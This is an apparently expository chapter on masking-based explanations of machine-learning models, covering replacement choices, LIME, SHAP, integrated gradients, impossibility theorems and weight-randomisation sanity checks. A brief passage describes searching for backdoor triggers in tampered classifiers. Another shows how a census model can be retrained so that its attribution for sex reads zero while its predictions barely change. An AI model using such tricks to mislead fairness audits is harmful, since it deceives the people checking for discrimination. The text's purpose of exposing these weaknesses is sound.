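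Hase and colleagues recommend mask tokens or attention masking for a model that hasn't been retrained. Attention masking requires control over the model's internals, and many current language models have no mask token. Sridhar and colleagues used a made-up placeholder word when masking text for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta.

### Generated infill and real alternatives

A generative model can fill the gap with content that fits its surroundings, which is called inpainting or infill. Medical imaging researchers have used it to replace lesions with healthy-looking tissue. Lindl and colleagues built infill into LIME and measured how realistic the altered pictures were using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a classifier's internal activations on real and altered pictures. Lower values mean a closer match. Infill from a model called LaMa scored 6.7, and flat colour scored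 30.5. Infill from an older model, DeepFill, scored 56.5, so generated content can be further from real photographs than flat colour is.

Good infill has the opposite problem, because it can restore what the tester removed. In one of Lindl and colleagues' pictures, the mask covered three rose hips but left a thin rim of each visible, and the infill model LaMa rebuilt them from the rims. In similar examples, the classifier's confidence stayed high until the researchers widened the mask by 8 pixels. LaMa then filled the area with background, and the confidence fell sharply. Someone who saw only the high confidence would have concluded that the classifier did not need the object.

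The same risk arises in searches for backdoor triggers, which are patterns that make a tampered classifier give a label chosen by an attacker. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) describes a search that replaces one region at a time with content from a diffusion model and checks whether the label changes. It uses a generic prompt and does not try to recover the original region, since an accurate recovery could preserve the trigger.

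Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, add two objections to infill. A picture that looks plausible to a person may still be unlike the training data, and the result depends on what the generator puts in the removed region. Saving and inspecting the filled pictures catches the worst fills, and filling the same region several times shows how much the result varies with the fill.

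A tester can also swap in a real alternative, such as "Panthers" for "Broncos", instead of a neutral filler. A well-chosen swap keeps the input natural, and the test measures exactly how much changing one name to the other changes the output. However, the result covers only that pair. If a model distinguishes football teams from cities but not one team from another, its output would stay the same with "Panthers" but change with "Denver". Swaps can also change more than the tester intended, for instance when one name is much rarer than the other.

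### Marginal and conditional replacement

A tester can draw many replacements and average the model's outputs. The draws can be marginal, taken from the whole dataset regardless of the features left in place, or conditional, limited to values that fit those features. Shuffling a column is marginal replacement, and infill that matches its surroundings is roughly conditional.

A two-feature model adapted from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum's *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) shows how much the two can differ. The model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁. In the input considered here, both features are 1, so the output is 1.

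| Feature removed | Expected output, marginal | Drop | Expected output, conditional | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Marginal removal of x₁ replaces it with 0 or 1 at equal odds, so the expected output falls to 0.5. Marginal removal of x₂ changes nothing, because the model never reads it. Conditional removal of x₁ replaces it with a value that occurs when x₂ is 1. Because x₂ is a copy of x₁, that value is always 1, and the output does not drop. Conditional removal therefore gives x₁ the same score as a feature the model ignores, even though the model depends entirely on x₁.

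Realistic infill can hide a classifier's reliance on the removed part. Suppose a classifier recognises cars only by the left headlight. If that headlight is removed, a good infill model will redraw it to match the right one, and the classifier's score will not change.

Marginal replacement gives the right answer in this example by using an input that never occurs, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. That is harmless here because we know the rule for every input, but a trained network's output on such an input may be arbitrary. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent, so a tester whose features are correlated has to choose one.

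### True to the model or true to the data

The case for marginal replacement is based on viewing the model as a device whose inputs cause its output. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's actual characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. A person's waist size usually changes when their weight does, but someone using the program can change the weight entry and leave the others as they are. This second kind of change is the one that shows what the program does. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, reaches the same conclusion and calls the conditional approach fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective.

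Janzing and colleagues also tested the two approaches on linear models. They defined a feature's correct score as its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average, and the marginal scores came closer to the correct ones. Chen and colleagues give the same expression as the formula for marginal Shapley values in a linear model, so the test was almost bound to favor marginal scores. The result won't persuade anyone who rejects that definition of a correct score.

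Critics of marginal replacement object that it can create implausible combinations of feature values. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's output on such combinations has little practical relevance. Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional replacement is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* raises the more practical objection that marginal scores can differ between two models that behave identically on all real data. In the copied-feature example, a second model that outputs x₂ would match the first on every real case, but marginal removal would assign all the reliance to x₂ instead of x₁.

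The paper shows how a developer could exploit this. It starts with a neural network that predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Further training penalised the network for changing its output when the entry for sex changed. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. Its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, but the conditional values were similar for both networks.

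The marginal score correctly shows that the new network no longer responds to the entry for sex. But the network still makes nearly the same predictions, presumably because other columns contain much of the same information. Reporting only that "the model does not use sex" would therefore be true but badly misleading to someone checking for discrimination. Conditional scores can expose the problem, although conditionally removing the sex column alone might miss it, because the other columns would partly restore the value. Chen and colleagues mention that simpler methods, such as looking for columns correlated with the sensitive one, can also expose the problem.

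*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* also reports an experiment on outliers. Each record had 20 features that were noisy copies of one hidden 0/1 value, except that in outliers the first five features copied the opposite value. A detector separated outliers from ordinary records perfectly. Marginal explanations failed to give the first five features the five highest scores in about a quarter of cases when there was little noise, and in two-thirds when there was the most. Conditional explanations failed much less often. The explanations were judged against how the outliers were generated, so the experiment favours conditional replacement for explaining the data but doesn't establish what the detector responded to.

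Chen and colleagues compared marginal and conditional Shapley values for two uses, explaining a model and finding which features affect an outcome. To test the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set them to their averages one at a time, starting with the top-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, since the conditional ranking gave credit to features that the model barely used. To test the second, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than marginal scores did. Marginal scores did about as well when they used a different model that spreads its weight across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while estimating the conditional scores took six hours.

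These results support Chen and colleagues' view that the choice of replacement depends on the purpose. Masking is usually meant to show what a trained model relies on, which calls for marginal replacement or a specific swap, with checks for strange inputs. A drop of zero under conditional replacement does not show that the model ignores a feature.

### Remedies that change the model

Another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to train the model on masked copies of texts, which Hase and colleagues call counterfactual training. Each copy keeps the label of the original text and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. On SNLI, BERT models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked inputs than BERT models trained normally, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across datasets. It did not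 fall on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, but it fell by 1.5 points on Evidence Inference, which deals with medical trials.

The bigger problem with retraining is that the explanation then describes a different model. In the copied-feature example, a model trained on masked inputs would learn to use x₂ whenever x₁ is missing. Masking x₁ would then cause no drop, even if the original model never used x₂. This matches the conditional answer, because training on masked inputs teaches a model to predict from whatever remains. The explanation therefore concerns the right model only if people will use the retrained model instead of the original. Retraining is also impossible for outsiders who can only query a model.

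Sridhar and colleagues offer a cheaper correction, MCal, which leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts its outputs:

corrected scores = W·z + b

Here z is the list of raw scores, one per class, W is a square table of weights and b is a list of offsets. With four classes, W has 16 weights and b has 4 offsets. Suppose a masked scan gets raw scores of 2 for "healthy" and 1 for "tumour". If W leaves the scores unchanged and b subtracts 1.5 from "healthy", the corrected scores are 0.5 and 1, and the prediction becomes "tumour". A standard optimiser chooses W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's prediction on the intact one. The problem is convex, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

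Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets: three of images, two of exam questions and three of tables. They measured missingness bias with the KL divergence defined in the previous section. Reported values include 0.170 nats uncorrected and 0.009 corrected for images, and 0.102 and 0.00002 for tables. MCal often left less bias than retraining, though not on the brain scans, where retraining reached 0.0007. The comparison somewhat favoured MCal because it used a separate correction for each amount of masking. With a single correction for all amounts, MCal usually did worse than retraining. It did not reduce accuracy on intact or masked inputs.

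Lower bias does not by itself mean better explanations. MCal optimises the corrected prediction towards "tumour" even when the mask hides the tumour, so it counteracts the legitimate effect of losing evidence as well as the distortion. Sridhar and colleagues also report better sufficiency scores for LIME and SHAP on the brain scans, but sufficiency scores are better when a prediction survives masking, which is close to what MCal optimises.

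Calibrating the outputs also means explaining a modified model, and Sridhar and colleagues write that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier. But the change is more limited than with retraining, because the correction uses only the original model's scores. If the copied-feature model outputs 0.5 whenever x₁ is masked, MCal can shift that number but cannot make it depend on x₂, so the reliance on x₁ stays visible. The correction can still change the size of the drops and, with several classes, their order. A careful report would give the uncorrected drops next to the corrected ones.

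Qiu and colleagues leave the model as it is and discount masked inputs that look unlike the data. They give each masked picture an inlier score between 0 and 1, based on how closely a second network's features for it match the nearest class. The original picture scores 1 and a fully grey one scores 0. For occlusion, the adjusted drop is:

adjusted drop = (score on the intact picture) − (inlier score) × (score on the masked picture)

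This formula can make a region look important merely because covering it makes the picture strange, which is the error that the adjustment should prevent. In the four-region example, painting region 1 grey lowered the score only from 0.90 to 0.88. If that masked picture had an inlier score of 0.5, the adjusted drop would be 0.90 − (0.5 × 0.88) = 0.46.

Evidence for the method is also mixed. With RISE, which builds its map from many random masks, the adjustment improved a standard deletion score by 1% to 3% on ImageNet but worsened it by 13% to 29% on Pascal VOC, a smaller collection of photographs. It improved results in all four comparisons only when the deletion score itself included the inlier score. Training the second network for ImageNet took 144 hours on four graphics processors.

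### Matching the replacement to the question

| Question | Replacement | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How will the model cope with a muddy lens or an empty field? | The damage itself, imitated as closely as possible | The result covers only that kind of damage |
| Does the answer depend on this name, number or diagnosis? | Real alternatives, several of them | A swap may change more than intended |
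| Does this model use this column of a table? | Marginal draws | Look for impossible combinations and predictions |
| Does this model use this part of a picture? | Dropped tokens if the model allows it, otherwise several colours and blur | Compare with masks of the same shape elsewhere |
| Does this model use this word? | Attention masking or a mask token, otherwise deletion | Confirm with a real alternative |
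| Does this feature carry information that the others lack? | Conditional draws or generated infill | A zero doesn't show that the model ignores it |

Using two replacement methods is often more informative than refining one. If replacing x₁ causes a drop with marginal draws but not with conditional draws, the model may use x₁ while other features carry the same information. Or the marginal draws may have created inputs on which the model behaves erratically. Real alternatives can help distinguish these explanations if the tester can find natural cases in which x₁ and those other features differ.

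## From single removals to a score for every feature

After choosing a replacement, the tester has to decide which features to mask together. Removing them one at a time misses redundancy between features, and masking every combination gives far too many results to read. Attribution methods run the model on many altered inputs and condense the results into one score per feature. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are among the most widely used.

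Masking several features together can reveal cues that single removals miss. In a medical triage task from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), the model's confidence was near its maximum. Removing any one word changed the probability by less than 0.01, and filler words rose in the ranking. LIME and two methods that estimate Shapley values, which all mask many words at once, ranked the three main signs of a stroke first.

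### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. LIME makes many copies of the input, removes a random selection of features from each, and runs the model on all of them. It then gives each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original:

weight = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally, LIME fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which features are present. The fit minimises the sum of the squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its copy's weight. The formula's coefficients are the scores, and the user can limit how many are non-zero to keep the explanation short.

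Under the "either" rule from the first section, the model outputs 1 if at least one of two features is present. A tester can run all four versions of the input and fit a linear formula to the outputs, giving weight 1 to the intact version, 0.5 to each version missing one feature and 0.25 to the version missing both. The best fit is 0.44 + 0.33·z₁ + 0.33·z₂, where each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Under the "and" rule, which requires both features, the best fit is −0.44 + 0.67·z₁ + 0.67·z₂. Neither formula describes its model well. For example, the "either" formula predicts 0.44 when both features are missing, but the model outputs 0.

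Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may fit badly if the model is highly non-linear near the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. They also warn that the choice of features limits what LIME can explain. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent regions can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole picture.

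LIME can still expose serious errors. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was 94% accurate on test data. For one message, the top-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

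### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For a model, imagine starting with every feature masked and restoring the features one at a time in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it returns, taken over all possible orders. With d features, the value for feature j is:

Shapley value = sum over subsets S without j of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

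Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S return before j.

If regions 1, 3 and 4 count as one feature, the photograph of the dog has two features. The score for "dog" was 0.10 with everything grey, 0.80 with only region 2 visible, 0.35 with only regions 1, 3 and 4 visible, and 0.90 with the photograph intact.

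| Feature | Change when it returns first | Change when it returns last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 2 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 | 0.625 |
| The rest | 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.175 |

The last change is the drop that occlusion measures, so a Shapley value averages that drop with the feature's effects when more of the picture is hidden. The two Shapley values add up to 0.80, the full difference in the model's output between the intact picture and the grey one.

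Shapley values also give credit to features whose removal alone doesn't change the output. In the three-feature model of Mothilal and colleagues, which needs x₁ and at least one of x₂ and x₃, removing x₁, x₂ or x₃ alone lowers the output by 1, 0 and 0 respectively, but their Shapley values are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes many runs, since the formula uses all 2ᵈ subsets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast method that works for every model is unlikely to exist. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, a set of ways to estimate Shapley values. One of these, Kernel SHAP, works like LIME but weights the copies differently. LIME gives most weight to nearly intact copies, while Kernel SHAP also gives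 high weight to nearly empty ones and makes the fitted formula match the model exactly on the intact and fully masked inputs. With four features, a copy with one or three features present has weight 0.25, and a copy with two has weight 0.125. These weights make the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the tester runs every subset.

Lundberg and Lee also showed that, among methods that give each feature a score and add the scores up, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores account for the whole output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases or preserves that feature's contribution in every context. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee all three. In the "either" example, LIME's two scores add up to 0.67, although the output fell by 1 when both features were missing.

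This uniqueness holds only after the tester has defined v(S), which depends on the replacement. The choice of replacement matters in the copied-feature model from the previous section, which outputs x₁ and ignores its exact copy x₂. Both features are 1 in the input, and the average output is 0.5.

| Present features | Output, marginal replacement | Output, conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
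| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of x₁ and x₂** | **0.5 and 0** | **0.25 and 0.25** |

With conditional replacement, whichever feature is restored first also reveals the other's value, so the two get equal credit. As with single conditional removals, the scores don't show that the model uses only x₁.

Janzing and colleagues point out that this seems to contradict a basic property of Shapley values, that a feature with no effect scores zero. The property holds for the function v but not for the model, because under conditional replacement, restoring x₂ changes v even though the model never reads x₂.

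### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients adds up slopes instead of removing features. The tester chooses a baseline, such as a black picture, and moves from it to the real input in small equal steps. At each step, the method computes how fast the output changes with each feature. A feature's score is its average slope along the way, multiplied by its total change:

score = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

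Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For a photograph and a black baseline, the intermediate inputs are darkened versions of the photograph. Computing the slopes normally requires access to the model's internals, so people who can only query a model usually can't use the method.

In Shrikumar and colleagues' example, the output stops rising once the sum of two inputs reaches 1, so the gradient is zero when both inputs are 1. Averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline of 0 still gives each input a score. Each input's slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each scores 0.5.

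Janzing and colleagues list properties that integrated gradients and Shapley values share when both use a fixed baseline. The scores add up to the model's output on the input minus its output on the baseline, features the model doesn't use score zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' scores. These properties don't fully determine the scores, so the two methods can disagree. For the model x₁·x₂², with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5, while integrated gradients gives 0.33 and 0.67. The methods agree on linear models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that the two methods' rankings of features matched exactly for a linear classifier but had a correlation of 0.62 for a non-linear one.

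### What one number per feature leaves out

The "either" and "and" rules show what information is lost in the condensing. We can apply integrated gradients by writing "and" as x₁·x₂ and "either" as x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂, which also accept values between 0 and 1. The baseline is 0.

| Rule | Single removals | LIME, with the weights above | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 and 0 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
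| And | 1 and 1 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same scores for both rules, so they can't show whether removing one feature would change the output. LIME gives different scores for the two rules, but a user who saw only 0.33 and 0.33 could not identify the "either" rule, because a model that outputs 0.33·x₁ + 0.33·x₂ would receive the same scores. The individual runs distinguish all of these models, so they are worth keeping, and the important ones are worth reporting.

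The scores also don't show whether a feature is related to the outcome that the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that give non-zero scores to features with no statistical association with the target. Suppose a model estimates people's body weight by subtracting the weight of their clothes from their weight when dressed. It relies on the weight of the clothes even if heavier people don't wear heavier clothes. A non-zero score for that feature correctly reflects how the model works, but it doesn't establish that the weight of the clothes is associated with body weight.

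### An impossibility theorem

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. They read a positive score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score near zero as a sign that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which concluded that rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival. They prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing for any method with two properties:

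- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output on the input minus the average output on the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal replacement have both properties.

Completeness can require a score of 0 for a feature that affects the output. Suppose a model has a single feature, t, and outputs f(t) = 4t(1 − t), which is 0 at t = 0, rises to 1 at t = 0.5 and returns to 0 at t = 1. With an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness requires a score of f(1) − f(0) = 0. But the slope at the input is −4, and lowering t from 1 to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.36. Integrated gradients also gives a score of 0, because the slope falls evenly from 4 at the baseline to −4 at the input, so the positive and negative slopes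 cancel out.

A model that always outputs 0 also gets a score of 0, as does one that outputs −4t(1 − t), whose slope at the input is 4. So you can't tell from the score alone whether the output is falling, constant or rising at the input as t increases. Models can also behave identically near the input and get different scores. Changing f only near the baseline, so that f(0) is −1, makes the score 1.

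The general theorem treats the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user wants to distinguish two behaviours near the input, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. They see only the scores and choose by any rule they like, including a random one. Specificity is the chance that the rule keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that it rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for every such rule:

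specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores can do equally well by always rejecting the first hypothesis, which gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, or by tossing a fair coin, which gives 0.5 for both.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with linear behaviour further away. Moderately sized ReLU networks, which compute piecewise linear functions, usually meet the second condition.

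Bilodeau and colleagues' proof extends the one-feature example to a model that is a sum of one-feature functions. Linearity lets them treat each function separately, and completeness makes each score equal the function's value at the input minus its average over the baseline. They can give this difference any value by changing the function's slope outside the neighbourhood, which leaves the behaviour near the input unchanged.

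Occlusion fails on the same models, even though its drops need not add up to any particular total. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, replacing a feature changes only the value of that feature's function, so the drop is again the function's value at the input minus its value at the replacement. In the example, replacing t = 1 with 0 leaves the output at 0. This correctly shows that the replacement makes no difference, but it doesn't show what a smaller change would do.

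### How often the scores mislead

A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. For models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, they found that the sign of the score can differ from the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time. For example, x² − x has a slope of 1 at x = 1, but its score there is −0.6 if the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6.

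They then tested neural networks on eight datasets. Five were tables, covering wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone (a shellfish), and three were collections of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained their outputs on 20 test examples. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time in small steps, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network at each step. They checked whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

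SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. The version of LIME used here made small random changes to the features instead of removing them, a method suited to questions about small changes. Every method was close to random guessing on the images.

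The results for tables are stronger evidence because they show that the failure occurs in ordinary trained networks. The image experiments treated each pixel as a feature and changed one pixel at a time, so they provide little evidence about the patches that testers usually mask. All the experiments involve small changes. SHAP compares the input with values from the whole dataset, and a score can be accurate for that comparison and still poorly predict the effect of a 10% change.

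### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For f(t) = 4t(1 − t), a user who wants to know the effect of lowering t from 1 to 0.9 can run the model at 0.9.

Testing a range of values takes more runs, but a limit on the model's slope makes it possible to calculate how many. Suppose the slope is never steeper than 1, and the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 in one direction can move the output by at least 0.01. If it can, the output must differ from the original over a stretch of values at least 0.01 wide, because the output can't change by more than the feature does. A random value in the range has at least a 20% chance of landing in that stretch, so eleven random values have at least a 91% chance of including one that does. The test gives no false alarms, because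 a feature with no effect won't change the output at any value.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that answering the same question with a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

Occlusion with a well-chosen replacement, such as "Panthers" for "Broncos", also queries the model directly and needs no theory of attribution. But the tester loses the convenience of a heat map that seems to show at once how much each feature matters.

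### Limits of the theorem and later results

The theorem concerns what a user can infer from SHAP and integrated gradients scores. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but both of these methods satisfy completeness and linearity. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which addresses a different problem, does prove that some requirements conflict. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retrained models and complete.

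The theorem doesn't apply when the user knows that the model is simple. For example, a linear model's scores reveal its slopes. The proof doesn't cover SHAP with conditional replacement, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result. The proof also doesn't cover features that are only present or absent, such as words that a tester either keeps or masks, because these can't change by small amounts. The "either" and "and" rules show that Shapley values can lose important information for these features too.

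Several later papers change the scores in an attempt to avoid the problem. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) replace the distant baseline with small random changes around the input. A feature's score depends on how much holding it fixed reduces the variance of the output. This would correctly detect that 4t(1 − t) is sensitive to t at t = 1. But −4t(1 − t) varies by the same amount and gets the same score, so a user can't tell from the score whether to raise or lower the feature.

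Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that completeness is too restrictive. They keep linearity and build scores for complex models from scores for very simple ones. In their introductory version, for models with two features between 0 and 1, a feature's score is the average output when that feature stays fixed and the other varies. For the model 4x₁(1 − x₁) with x₁ = 1, x₁ scores 0 and x₂, which has no effect on the output, scores 0.67. Their framework allows other choices, but this one would mislead anyone asking which feature the model uses.

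SHAP can be more reliable when a user combines scores from many inputs, but this can still fail. In an example from *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025), the data points lie on a ring, and one feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point even though the model's output clearly varies with it. This is possible because marginal replacement also runs the model on points off the ring, where its outputs can cancel the feature's effect.

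To fix this, they shuffle each column of the table separately before computing the scores. They prove that a small average absolute score then means that the feature has little effect on the output and is safe to discard. A large score does not guarantee that the feature matters, because it may reflect only the model's behaviour on unrealistic shuffled rows.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the negative results to other kinds of explanation. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction left open. SHAP values are uninformative in this sense if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree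 can keep that average and those outputs the same and still make any predictions at a finite set of other points. SHAP values become informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth.

Gradients are also uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but they become informative if the user knows limits on how steep the function's slopes are and how fast they change. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. These results don't contradict the guarantee for shuffled columns, because Günther and colleagues study what a user can rule out with certainty and leave for future work conclusions that are only highly probable. Their proofs cover only tabular data.

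Günther and colleagues still consider such explanations useful for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional misleading explanation does little harm. For high-stakes uses, they recommend giving the user more information about the model, such as how complex it is or how quickly its output can change.

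## Testing whether an attribution method tracks the model

An attribution map that traces the outline of a dog looks convincing whether or not the classifier uses the dog. Checking the map is hard because nobody knows what an ordinary trained network relies on. Researchers can test the attribution method by damaging the model and seeing whether the map changes, or by training a model to rely on a marker they planted and seeing whether the map highlights it.

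### Randomising the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If a map stays the same after random numbers replace the weights, it can't be showing what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute the map for a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the top layer, the one closest to the output, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
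3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 rounds, one for each block of layers. In another version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised a single layer and left the others as trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses several measures to compare a trained model's maps with the maps produced after its weights are randomized. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders match and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps patch by patch and is 1 if they are identical. If the maps depend on the weights, both measures should be low.

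When the model's weights were randomized, plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which scores coarse regions using gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network to produce cleaner pictures, failed the test. Its maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the GradCAM map, did no better. GradCAM's pass is not clear-cut, because its structural similarity (SSIM) scores on Inception v3 were grouped with those of the two failing methods.

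### Shuffling the labels

In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of changing the network's weights. They trained a network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could only do this by memorising them, so its accuracy on new pictures was no better than chance. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network was trained on true or random diagnoses, it doesn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

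The maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and GradCAM's became more fragmented. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had only memorised its labels and couldn't recognise digits. This is weaker evidence against Guided Backprop than it seems, because a correct map of that network might also highlight the digit. To memorise labels, a network has to tell the pictures apart, and pictures of digits on a black background differ only in their strokes.

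### The resemblance to edge detection

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses only the picture, so its output can't explain any model, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that this output looks strikingly like the maps from several attribution methods. A person who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may take it as evidence that the classifier relied on the bird.

A very small network shows how a gradient map can outline edges even without training. The network slides one 3-by-3-pixel filter over the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine results that include that pixel are positive. In a uniform area this pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it, whether the filter is random or trained.

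Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value adds another source of resemblance, because the picture becomes a factor in the score. Adebayo and colleagues show that the picture's structure dominates the product, especially when most of the picture is black.

### How signs and black pixels affect the verdict

The result for integrated gradients depends on how the maps are compared. Adebayo and colleagues first reported that untrained networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). In a 2018 note about that paper, Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped to invent integrated gradients, defended the method and traced the similarity to two choices in the analysis.

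One choice was to ignore the signs of the scores. Suppose four pixels score 4, 3, 2 and 1 with the trained network and −4, 3, 2 and 1 with the random one. The rank correlation is 1 if the signs are ignored, because the orders match, but −0.2 if they are kept, because the first pixel drops from the top to the bottom.

The other choice was to include black pixels. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black always scores zero, whatever the weights, and nearly 80% of a typical picture in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is black. If a share k of the pixels score zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation for a large picture is:

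rank correlation = 3k / (3k + (1 − k)²)

When scores are ranked by absolute value, two maps that share only their zero-scored black pixels have a rank correlation of 0.86 if half the pixels are black and 0.98 if 80% are. When Sundararajan and Taly excluded the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized. It fell no further because brightness still multiplies every score, and they found that random numbers multiplied by the same brightness values correlate at 0.42. The ordinary correlation between signed scores fell to 0.

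The later paper *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports both signed and unsigned results and also finds that the signed correlation drops to zero almost at once. The remaining dispute is over how much the signs matter to people. In a map that shows only absolute values, the bird is still visible after several blocks of the network have been randomized. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores separately, but they studied only integrated gradients on MNIST and do not claim that attribution methods are trustworthy.

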